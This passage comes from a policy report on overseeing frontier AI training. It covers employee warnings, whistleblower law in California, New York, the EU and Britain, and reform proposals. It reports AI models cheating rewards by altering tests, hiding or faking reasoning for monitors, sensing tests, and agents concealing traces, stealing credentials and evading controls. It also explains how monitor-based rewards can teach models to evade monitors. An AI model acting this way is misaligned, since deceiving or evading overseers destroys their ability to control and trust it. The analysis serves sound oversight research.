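| Internal use | Yes: reviews, at least for the most capable models | Monitoring records, within limits the company sets | No |
| Release | Yes: safeguards that match the model's abilities | Public reports | No |

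An evaluator who finds something alarming can warn the company's leaders and, within the agreed limits, the public. This puts more pressure on a developer than a confidential summary sent to California. But Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, and no American law requires OpenAI to invite them back.

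## What do employees say about oversight during training, and what does it show?

Since 2024, employees of the leading AI companies have warned that outsiders know too little about models in development, and that competition leaves too little time to make those models safe. Their testimony is good evidence of what they see at work, but weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Lawmakers could address some of their concerns, such as the internal use of models too dangerous to release. Others, such as models hiding their reasoning, are unsolved research problems that no existing rule would fix.

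### Two open letters

On 4 June 2024, 11 current and former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Only five of the 13 still worked at either company, and four of those five withheld their names. The group wrote that AI companies knew a great deal about what their systems could do and how good their safeguards were, but had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They added that confidentiality agreements kept staff from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws focused on illegal acts, while many of the risks weren't yet regulated.

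In their letter, the employees demanded that the companies stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, support open criticism that protects trade secrets, and not punish staff who go public after other channels fail. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members, according to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*. The letter didn't single out training. At the time, neither the EU's duties for general-purpose models nor the American state laws applied yet.

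A much larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier" on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and later passed 1,200. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in Business Today. They did not ask for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* said they wanted the ability to brake if necessary.

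akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatures on the first day. Anthropic accounted for 533 of them, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191 and Meta for 62. Almost a quarter of the signatories were anonymous. Some of the others could observe training directly. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, commented that models were doing more of the work every month, including the design and analysis of experiments. But the list also includes a recruiter and an account executive, whose jobs probably gave them little view of a training run.

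Two OpenAI employees commented on oversight before release. Jason Wolfe wanted companies to be more open about frontier training and internal use, so that the public could make decisions about them. Brandon Houghton warned that if rules covered only public models, the most advanced abilities might move into private systems that independent experts couldn't examine. The joint statement included neither point, so the number of signatures doesn't measure support for any particular rule on training.

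### Jacob Coxon and the New York hearing

Jacob Coxon signed the July letter as an Anthropic employee and resigned on 8 September. He had spent three years on pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The post received more than 150 million views within two days (Fortune, 2026).

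The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* stressed that he considered the companies' safety work inadequate under such competitive pressure, not fake. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors but worried that it would cut corners later. In an interview relayed by eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, he said current systems weren't an immediate threat to civilisation. In these statements, he described no specific violation that regulators could investigate.

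Fortune complained that warnings like Coxon's left the public unsure what to do. He was somewhat more specific at a New York City Council hearing on 5 October, where he said that developers didn't know how to prevent models from forming their own goals and lacked the safeguards to stop models from acting on them (The Korea Times, *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*). He asked for frontier development to slow down so that researchers could work on control. The Council was considering a "kill switch" to shut down rogue systems, and Coxon thought it might help in the short term but wouldn't be enough (The Business Times, *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon testifies at New York City Council AI hearing*).

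Two other former researchers testified remotely. Alex Turner, previously at Google DeepMind, answered a question about competition with China by warning that American companies might be building an adversary at home. Daniel Kokotajlo, previously at OpenAI, asked for more transparency and slower development, according to Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Kokotajlo had signed the 2024 letter as a former employee, so he had left OpenAI at least 28 months before the hearing. He could describe the culture he had worked in, but he had no first-hand experience of the company's current training runs.

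Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta testified under oath to the New York City Council. Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, asked them to quantify the risk of a catastrophe, and none did. OpenAI's Morgan Dwyer replied that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. She added that companies shouldn't train models without an "extremely strong case" that people can keep them under control (KSAT, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026).

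Dwyer's standard is stricter than any American law, since SB 53 lets a company start training without proving that it can control the result. California probably couldn't fine OpenAI for failing to meet it unless the company wrote it into its published framework. Dugan reports in *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* that Menin also raised Sam Altman's recent remark that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits. Dwyer answered that some risks were clearly unacceptable, but that as many people as possible should get the technology.

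One of the Council's bills would require outside validation of some systems before a company deploys them in the city. That check would come after the stages that most worried the former researchers.

### What employees told Axios

On 24 November, Mills published an account of unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic, based on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. The sources described test results and arguments that outsiders couldn't see. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be safely released, and that in internal tests the models had become difficult or even impossible to contain or control.

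One technical reason the sources gave is that more capable models are better at finding ways to earn rewards by cheating during reinforcement learning. The other is that developers rely on reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but the most advanced models sometimes hid this reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought their leaders had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

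Some sources thought researchers could solve the problems, while others wanted to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models inside the companies and give customers only limited access, through products for business and science. But Business Today reported that researchers also saw risks in internal testing and use.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow model releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Only Anthropic's reply directly addressed training and internal use. International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* pointed out that the article contained no response from executives to the specific charge about profits.

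### Which concerns could a law address?

| Concern | Stage | Missing rule | Would the rule solve the problem? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models cheat to earn rewards | Post-training | A duty to report near misses during training | No, but outsiders could learn of it sooner |
| Models hide their reasoning | Post-training, evaluation and internal use | A duty to disclose design choices that make models harder to monitor | No, but it could discourage companies from making it worse |
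| Staff use models that are too dangerous to release | Internal use | An outside check before internal use and during it | Mostly, if the checker can test the model reliably |
| Competition pushes executives to take risks | Every stage, especially the decision to start or resume training | An outsider's power to stop training | Partly, within one country |

Reinforcement learning can encourage cheating even if a model rarely cheats at first. Suppose a model attempts a very hard programming task 1,000 times. It works honestly in 990 attempts and passes in 10 of those. In the remaining 10 attempts, it alters the test so that any answer passes. Cheating makes up 1% of the attempts but half of the rewarded ones, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

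The developer can fix that test, but researchers have no general way to write tests that a more capable model can't cheat. Until they do, a law can't require companies to use one, though it could make them look for cheating during training and report what they find. OpenAI didn't measure how much cheating had increased during one of its training runs until after the Hugging Face break-in.

Hidden reasoning is harder to address because a careless attempt to prevent it can make it worse. A monitor might catch eight of the 10 dishonest attempts because the model wrote down its plan to cheat. If the developer withholds the reward from those eight, the model is still rewarded for the two that didn't mention the plan. Over a long training run, it may learn to cheat without writing about it. A legal duty to monitor training could therefore backfire if a company also used the monitor's findings to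 decide which attempts to reward.

Coxon told Axios that models know when someone is testing them and think about it, and that this was now "just a daily fact" of working with them. This also affects rules that depend on test results, including the EU's Model Reports and the summaries sent to California, because a company could run every test it had promised and still send regulators a misleadingly reassuring result.

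A company's choices affect how easily anyone can monitor its models. OpenAI fired three safety researchers in the autumn of 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, they said they had raised concerns internally about possible new designs that could speed up progress but make models harder to understand or control. OpenAI said it fired them for mishandling sensitive information, not for speaking about safety, and the researchers disputed this. OpenAI's research leaders did agree with them that keeping models monitorable required a commitment from the whole industry.

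A company chooses a model's basic design before pre-training, and no American law requires it to tell anyone if the design will make the model harder to monitor. METR's staff at Anthropic can't see model designs. Companies have a good reason to keep designs secret, because a leak could help a competitor. But a company could keep the details of a new design secret and still disclose that it reduces what the company's monitors can read.

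The internal use of models judged too dangerous to release is more clearly a legal gap. Suppose the developer in the example cancels its release in November because the model is too dangerous, but its staff keep using it. The states would still receive confidential summaries, but the developer would not have to publish a report, so the public would learn less about this model than about a safer one that went on sale. This is close to what Houghton feared. Lawmakers could fix it by applying the same duties to internal use, without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

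Employees and executives largely agree about commercial pressure. After the Hugging Face incident, Altman said that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would be better off if all of them held back, but each gains by going ahead whatever the others do. A national law could ease this pressure between domestic rivals but couldn't bind a foreign competitor, which is why the July signatories wanted an international effort. They also wanted new technical tools because countries would need to check that others were keeping to an agreement.

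### How reliable is the testimony?

The Axios report is hard to check because its sources are anonymous. Mills drew on people inside and outside the companies for at least part of the account, so it is unclear how many of the two dozen had worked directly with the models. The claim that some models were impossible to control came without model names, dates or test results. If ten people had heard about the same failed test, readers could mistake it for ten separate failures. But an employee who gave such details could easily be identified and lose their job.

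No representative survey of staff at the frontier developers appears to exist, so nobody knows what a typical employee thinks. The 62 Meta employees who signed the July letter may be very different from the company's tens of thousands of other staff. The nearest substitute is an older survey of 51 experts, cited in *Coordinated Pausing*, in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. The survey covered what companies should do rather than what employees had seen them do, and it predates the models that now worry staff.

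Even the people who signed the July letter disagreed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, while Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently need a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban. Danny Sawyer of Google signed even though he believed an attempt to pace AI could do more harm than good. Hadfield also wrote that he had seen how the pace puts pressure on companies to cut corners on safety. That observation is more useful for judging oversight than anyone's forecast, because he was describing his own workplace.

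The forecasts deserve more caution, since inside access evidently doesn't guarantee good predictions. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. This was his personal estimate, and other serious researchers put the figure far lower. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport recalled hearing in 2023 about a former OpenAI engineer who was certain the company was months away from runaway self-improvement.

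Money could bias people on both sides. Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares would have vested, so he was probably not trying to raise the company's value, but he still had equity in OpenAI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called the fears a distraction, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are too powerful*. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, so a slowdown could cost it a lot.

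Critics also say that alarm is a form of publicity because it makes the products sound powerful, and that it invites regulation only the largest companies can afford. This criticism has some merit. Mowshowitz reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July letter, and a coordinated slowdown could protect the lead of the companies already in front.

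But the charge explains executives' behaviour better than their staff's. Coxon gave up his shares, and the people who spoke to Mills suggested that their employers' best products might never go on sale. Anthropic's shares fell below their IPO price in early trading on the day the article appeared, though nobody has shown that the article caused this. Wolfe's request for transparency about training and internal use is also hard to explain as an attempt to favour incumbents, because they run the largest training runs and would have the most to disclose.

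The technical claims have the strongest independent support. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's agents had disguised some of their commands and tried to learn how a test's scorer worked. The security firm Asymmetric Security reported that OpenAI agents had hidden traces of their activity after getting into government websites, according to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. OpenAI's own review found that a model had taken internal files and credentials from an Australian government system in June, as Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged data mishandling* reported. That review isn't independent, but the company had no obvious reason to invent the finding.

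None of this confirms that the newest models write misleading reasoning for their monitors. An agent can delete a record of its actions without having learned to disguise its reasoning, and most of the public evidence concerns models from the summer or earlier. The evaluators working inside the companies could test the claim about the newest models directly.

The evidence on whether executives always put profit first is mixed. The pauses of 2026 suggest they don't, but most of those followed an incident, and employees don't necessarily know what their leaders would decide next time. The FTC's investigation could produce internal records of past decisions. METR's staff at Anthropic may become the first outsiders able to watch executives choose between addressing a safety concern and meeting a deadline.

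## Can employees lawfully report what they see before release?

Employees can lawfully report some of what they see during training. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, the law protects them best when they report that their company has broken a rule. Since January 2026, SB 53 has also protected certain employees who report a catastrophic danger, even if the company has broken no law. New York, Britain and the EU protect more people or a wider range of reports.

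### Why most laws ask about illegality

Most American employers can dismiss a worker for any reason the law doesn't forbid, and whistleblower laws forbid dismissing workers for some kinds of reporting. Under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, an employer can't punish an employee for telling a government agency or a superior about something she has reasonable cause to believe is illegal.

This limit makes sense because courts know how to decide whether a company broke a law, but would struggle to settle a dispute between researchers about risk. Agencies can also usually act on a violation once they learn of it. The approach suits industries with detailed safety rules, where a reactor operator who sees a colleague skip a compulsory inspection can point to the rule that was broken.

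An AI engineer often can't lawfully report what they see before release. Whistleblower protections mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and no American law sets how closely a company must monitor a training run or how dangerous a model it may build, so a reckless decision may be legal. The staff who signed the 2024 open letter "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" complained about this gap.

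### Who can report what under SB 53

Any employee in California can report a violation of SB 53 itself, because section 1102.5 covers every state law. A company violates SB 53 if it breaks its own safety framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or fails to report a critical safety incident on time. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, employees are legally protected for the first time when they correct a company's claims about its framework, but only if they go to the authorities.

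A smaller group, "covered employees", can also report dangers that break no law. These are employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. The danger must be specific and substantial and come from what SB 53 defines as a catastrophic risk. The Institute points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough. Hundreds of deaths might not be enough either, if they happened in separate incidents.

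Exactly who is covered is unclear, and a court may have to decide. The Institute's broad reading includes anyone with some responsibility for information security, while the narrow reading includes only safety team members who work on catastrophic risk.

SB 53's employee rules cover a broader range of models than the rest of the law. The definitions in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* and Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* refer to foundation models, which are general-purpose models of any size. The company's duties mostly refer to frontier models, a term that may exclude a half-trained model still below the compute threshold. A covered employee could still report a danger from that model.

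SB 53 doesn't extend this protection to contractors, whom AI companies often hire to attack their models in search of weaknesses. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill in the same late amendments that weakened its reporting duties, according to the California Assembly committee analysis. The law doesn't protect outside evaluators either, including METR's staff at Anthropic.

### An engineer notices a monitoring failure

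Suppose an engineer at the example developer works on making its reinforcement-learning runs faster and has no safety duties. On 10 May 2027 she discovers that the software recording the agents' actions has been down for six hours. Her manager restarts it, doesn't check what the agents did while it was down, and lets the run continue.

An employee whose job is to make training faster is probably not a covered employee. She would have a better argument if she also maintained the sandbox or answered security alerts, because that work addresses the risk that a model escapes.

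Even a covered employee would struggle to report this failure as a catastrophic danger. Six hours without records is worrying, but it doesn't by itself suggest that 50 people could die. If the software simply crashed, the failure isn't a critical safety incident either, because the relevant category requires a model to have deceived its developer.

An employee's best basis for a report is the company's own framework. If the framework promises to record everything agents do during training and the company doesn't, it has arguably broken SB 53, and any employee can report that. The employee doesn't have to be right, as long as she has reasonable cause for her belief.

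| What the engineer knows | Does California law protect her if she tells the Attorney General? |
|---|---|
| The software crashed, and the framework promises to record every action | Probably, whatever her job is |
| The software crashed, and the framework promises "appropriate" monitoring | Doubtful |
| A model switched the software off to deceive staff, in a way that clearly increased catastrophic risk | Yes, if the company hasn't reported it by 25 May; before then, probably only if she is a covered employee |

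A vague framework therefore also leaves employees with less that they can safely report.

### What happens to a report

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior or a covered colleague with the power to investigate. They don't have the same protection if they report a danger to the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives the companies' incident reports. But they can report violations to the office, because it is a government agency. SB 53 doesn't expressly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency.

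Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), a law firm's summary, the company must update the employee on its investigation every month and send summaries to its officers and directors every quarter. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* notes that a director or officer accused in a report doesn't get the summary.

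This gives directors a regular account of their staff's concerns, which few of the other rules do. But the reports may not stay anonymous. If only four engineers can read a run's logs, a report that quotes them must have come from one of those four, and SB 53 doesn't explicitly bar the company from trying to find out which one. The Institute adds that an employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but must meet the higher standard of reasonable cause to sue if the company retaliates.

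An employee who sues has a fair chance, because once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can win damages and legal fees, and a court can order the company to stop retaliating. The state's own fine is at most $10,000 per violation, which the example developer earns in less than three minutes.

The bigger weakness is that officials may be unable to act on a report of a danger that breaks no law. The Institute doubts that the Attorney General has a clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. The public may not hear about the report either, because state records requests can't be used to obtain it, according to CalMatters.

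### New York, the EU and Britain

New York's RAISE Act had no whistleblower protections when Kwon and Casper compared it with SB 53 in January 2026. New York needs them less because section 740 of its general Labor Law already protects employees and many contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The danger doesn't have to be illegal or threaten 50 people. Employees normally have to try telling their employer before they go to a public body.

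In the EU, the Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers contractors, suppliers' staff and former employees, and extends to relatives who could suffer retaliation at work. The Institute notes that spouses around San Francisco often both work in AI, so protection for relatives could matter there too. Since November 2025, people have also been able to report anonymously to the AI Office through its own encrypted channel.

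The Directive still requires a breach, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that never leaves the company. But a breach includes conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without strictly violating it, and a person needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the matter falls within the Directive. An engineer in Dublin who relied on Pistillo's reading of the Act might therefore keep her protection even if a court later rejected that reading. Irish law also protects reports that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if no law has been broken.

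British law similarly protects workers who report that someone's health or safety is, or is likely to be, in danger, if they reasonably believe that this is true and that reporting it is in the public interest. This covers staff at Google DeepMind's London headquarters. Parliament wrote the rule in the 1990s for accidents such as ferry sinkings and rail crashes, so its application to a training run is untested.

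| Place | Who is protected? | Can they report a lawful danger? | Can they go public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Employees | Only covered employees, and only a catastrophic danger | Not expressly |
| New York | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Yes, if it is substantial and specific | No |
| EU Directive | Most people with a work-related link to the company | Only if it defeats the purpose of an EU rule, though national law may go further | Yes, if official channels fail or the danger is imminent |
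| Britain | Workers, including some contractors | Yes | In limited circumstances |

The engineer who saw the monitoring failure would still have some difficulty in New York, Dublin or London, because she would have to explain how six hours without records endangered anyone. But she wouldn't have to show that it endangered more than 50 people, or that safety was part of her job.

### The federal bill

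Congress has not passed a whistleblower law for AI companies. Senators from both parties introduced one, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on 15 May 2025. In late September 2026, its main sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Lau and colleagues reported that Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, so Grassley's party will lose the committee chairs, but the bill also has Democratic sponsors.

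The bill would protect employees, former employees and contractors nationwide who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. It would also cover reports of security weaknesses that might let someone steal AI technology, so an engineer who found a partly trained model's weights on an unprotected computer could report it before anyone copied them. A worker who won her case would get her job back and twice her lost pay.

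Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but find several gaps. The bill protects reports of a danger only if the company has failed to "appropriately respond" to it, a phrase the bill doesn't define. In the example, the developer could argue that restarting the software was an appropriate response. The bill also covers breaches of federal law but not state law, so an employee who reported that a developer had broken its SB 53 framework would still depend on California's protection. Employees of independent evaluators aren't covered unless they personally have a contract with the developer.

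### Contracts, shares and trade secrets

Employees also have to consider what they have signed. A confidentiality agreement stops them from sharing company information, and a non-disparagement agreement stops them from criticising the company, even with information that is already public. In 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo risked losing nearly $2 million in OpenAI shares by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), OpenAI backed down because of press coverage, and the law offered him little help.

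OpenAI then released most former employees from these terms and said it wouldn't take back shares they already owned. Anthropic promised in its 2024 scaling policy not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discourage staff from publicly raising safety concerns. SB 53 turned part of this into law by banning contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the authorities, though a contract can still restrict what they tell journalists.

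The fear of losing unvested shares can keep employees quiet even when no contract requires it. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and expects $3 million in shares that haven't yet vested. If her employer dismissed her illegally and she won her case a year later, the federal bill would give her $800,000 in double back pay. Gitau and colleagues warn that she might not recover the $3 million, because the case law on unvested shares is unsettled. Employees on work visas also risk having to leave the country, because they usually have 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor.

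Trade-secret law also limits what employees can safely disclose. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. It doesn't clearly protect someone who hands over training logs to prove a danger that breaks no law. A careful employee could describe the danger without attaching the logs, but officials would then find the report harder to check. The EU Directive gives more protection, treating the disclosure of a trade secret as lawful if the report meets the directive's conditions.

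### How much can whistleblowing achieve?

No employee appears to have said publicly that they used SB 53's protections. This is weak evidence that nobody has, because the reports are confidential and the Attorney General's first annual summary of them isn't due until January 2027. Earlier, in July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators.

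The best-known warnings of 2026, from Jacob Coxon and the people who spoke to Mills, went to the public rather than to officials. People may prefer the press because a news story puts immediate pressure on a company, while an official given the same information may have no power to act.

Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discrimination, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that this uncertainty discourages the employees who stay.

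Whistleblowing is most useful against concealment, because employees may know what the company didn't show its auditors. Executives who know this have a reason not to lie.

But somebody has to notice the problem, realise that the law covers it and accept the risk to their career. Suppose ten engineers could have seen the monitoring failure. Each has a 60% chance of noticing it, a 50% chance of then recognising it as reportable and, if they do, a 30% chance of being willing to report it. Each engineer then has a 9% chance of reporting, so if they act independently, there is about a 61% chance that at least one does. If the law protected only two of them and the other eight stayed silent, that chance would fall to about 17%. These figures are invented, but they show why it matters who counts as a covered employee.

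Colleagues influence each other's judgment, so if a respected manager says that a failure is minor, all ten employees may believe it. OpenAI's staff saw warning signs before the attack on Hugging Face but seem to have misjudged the danger. Protection from retaliation doesn't help when nobody thinks there is anything to report. An inspector with a checklist might have asked about the agents' internet access even without suspecting a problem.

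Automation could also leave fewer witnesses. If one model runs the experiments overnight and another checks the logs, a failure may happen without any employee seeing it.

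## Which reforms would extend oversight to training, and what would they cost?

The cheapest useful reforms would make companies tell a regulator about large training runs and report near misses. Both would give officials information they rarely get now about unreleased models. Letting an outsider stop training could prevent more harm, but it would cost more, and few governments have the expertise to use that power well. As of December 2026, Congress hasn't passed any of the federal proposals.

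Here are six possible reforms, starting with the least intrusive:

| Reform | What triggers it | What the regulator receives | Who can stop the work | Gap it closes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration of training runs | Plans for a run above a set size | The run's size, dates and location | Nobody | Officials don't know which models exist |
| Near-miss reports | A model gets around its controls, or someone reaches the weights, even if nobody is hurt | A short report within days | Nobody directly | State laws mostly require reports only after injuries or very large losses |
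| Audits and inspections | A fixed date or an incident | An outsider's findings | Nobody directly | Officials can't check what companies tell them |
| Safety cases | The start of a run or of internal use | The developer's evidence that the work is safe | The regulator, by rejecting the evidence | Work continues unless somebody shows that it is dangerous |
| Common limits | A model reaches an agreed level | Measurements taken during training | The companies, or a regulator if the limit becomes law | No company wants to stop alone |
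| Licensing | An application to train | The developer's full plans | The regulator, by refusing or withdrawing the licence | No outsider can forbid a run |

### Registering training runs

A registration rule would require a developer to send the government a notice, which could fit on one page, before starting a large training run. President Biden's reporting duty required this until President Trump revoked it, and the European Commission gets similar notices for models intended for the EU market.

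Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act*, a federal bill, on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, a large developer couldn't "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement with a new under secretary of commerce for AI security (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). As in New York, the statement would name the company, its offices and its main owners, but not its training runs. The fine for having no statement would be $10,000 a day, ten times New York's. Lawmakers could close most of this gap in oversight of training by requiring the statement to list each planned run.

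The bill defines a large developer as one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over 36 months. This definition would cover a well-funded company with modest sales, which California's $500 million revenue test excludes, but not a company with no revenue, however much it spent. Anthropic's proposed rules would cover companies that meet either a revenue or a spending test, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

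Developers could object that the size and timing of a run are trade secrets, because they tell competitors how much a company is investing and roughly when to expect its next model. But officials can keep a one-page notice confidential, and some companies already publish more revealing figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported that the success rate of the company's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI wants the law to make all developers publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

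A compute threshold can also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its threshold but not lower it. If better methods let a developer build a dangerous model with half of 10^26 FLOP, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

### Reporting near misses

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its part in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company's request for "monitoring of frontier models under training or evaluation for potential serious incidents". The incidents OpenAI meant involve conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection throughout development against models that get around a company's internal controls.

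Accounts conflict on when OpenAI opposed SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company lobbied against the bill in 2025, while Engadget says OpenAI opposed it in 2024. SB 53 didn't exist in 2024, so Engadget may have confused it with the tougher bill that Newsom vetoed that year.

The requested amendment would require companies to look for near misses, but OpenAI's quoted wording doesn't clearly require them to report what they find to the state. California would also have to change its definition of a critical safety incident, under which a loss of control is reportable only if someone is injured or killed.

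The FRONTIER Act would remove that condition. Developers would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model or unauthorised access to its weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. OpenAI's staff noticed around 26 May that agents had broken the rules by reaching the internet. If that counted as a loss of control, OpenAI's report would have been due by about 29 May, 43 days before the attack on Hugging Face began.

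However, the bill doesn't define loss of control, and a developer could argue that agents that misuse an internet connection are still under the developer's control. The bill also covers only models "made available or used" in commerce, which a company might say excludes a model still in training. The bill's repeated references to development make that reading doubtful, but lawmakers could easily settle the point.

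A rule that required developers to report every flagged event could overwhelm officials. If a developer's agents attempt a million tasks a day and its monitoring software wrongly flags 0.1% of them, there will be 1,000 false alarms a day. A law should therefore require reports only of events that staff have confirmed, and perhaps a monthly count of the rest.

Security is a more serious concern, because a full account of how a model escaped could help someone attack the same company. The FRONTIER Act would restrict reports to officials who need to see them, but it would let state attorneys general opt in to receive copies, so thieves would have more offices to target. A short first report would reduce this risk if the company withheld the technical details until it had fixed the flaw.

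Monitoring itself is expensive. OpenAI says its stronger safeguards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and use a meaningful amount of computing power, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. But most of that money goes to finding and stopping dangerous behaviour, which a careful company would do anyway, so reporting the findings adds little to the cost.

### Audits and inspections

An auditor can discover what a company has failed to report. The FRONTIER Act would require two kinds of outside review. Large developers would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own safety frameworks, much as Illinois will require from 2028. The very largest developers would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" to judge whether their precautions are good enough. That organisation would report to the government at least every six months,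 and its work would cover models that only the company's staff use.

That second review would fix a weakness of the state laws, which let a company follow a poor framework without penalty. But the bill sets a strange standard, under which precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $100 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that costs $1 trillion. The expected loss is $10 billion, so on a simple reading the model passes, even though the people harmed in the disaster might have received none of the benefits.

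The example developer might avoid this review. To count as very large, it would need to have earned more than $5 billion in revenue over 36 months and spent $10 billion on AI development. It earned $2 billion last year, so it meets the revenue threshold only if it earned more than $3 billion in the two years before that.

In September 2026, Senate negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). They also considered a "duty of care", under which the secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as reasonable.

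The main difficulty is finding qualified people. Few evaluators now work inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies compete to hire the same experts. Auditors also have a reason to please the developers who pay them. The FRONTIER Act would counter this by letting the government revoke an auditor's licence if models the auditor had approved proved inadequately protected. This is a strong incentive, though it might deter good organisations from applying.

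This system would take time to build. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, officials would have until 28 December that year to write the licensing rules. If they licensed the first organisation able to take a client on 1 March 2028, the largest developers would have until 1 March 2029 to hire a licensed organisation.

Congress could speed this up by paying for government expertise. The Great American AI Act, the draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal testing centre CAISI, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. That is less than the example developer earns in three weeks.

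### Safety cases before training or internal use

If safety cases were mandatory, a developer couldn't begin its planned work until a regulator had accepted its case.

None of the main federal proposals requires this. The FRONTIER Act comes closest for internal use, because a company's framework would have to explain how it decides whether staff may use a model at all, whereas California requires a review only before a company uses a model "extensively". The company would still make the decision itself under the federal bill.

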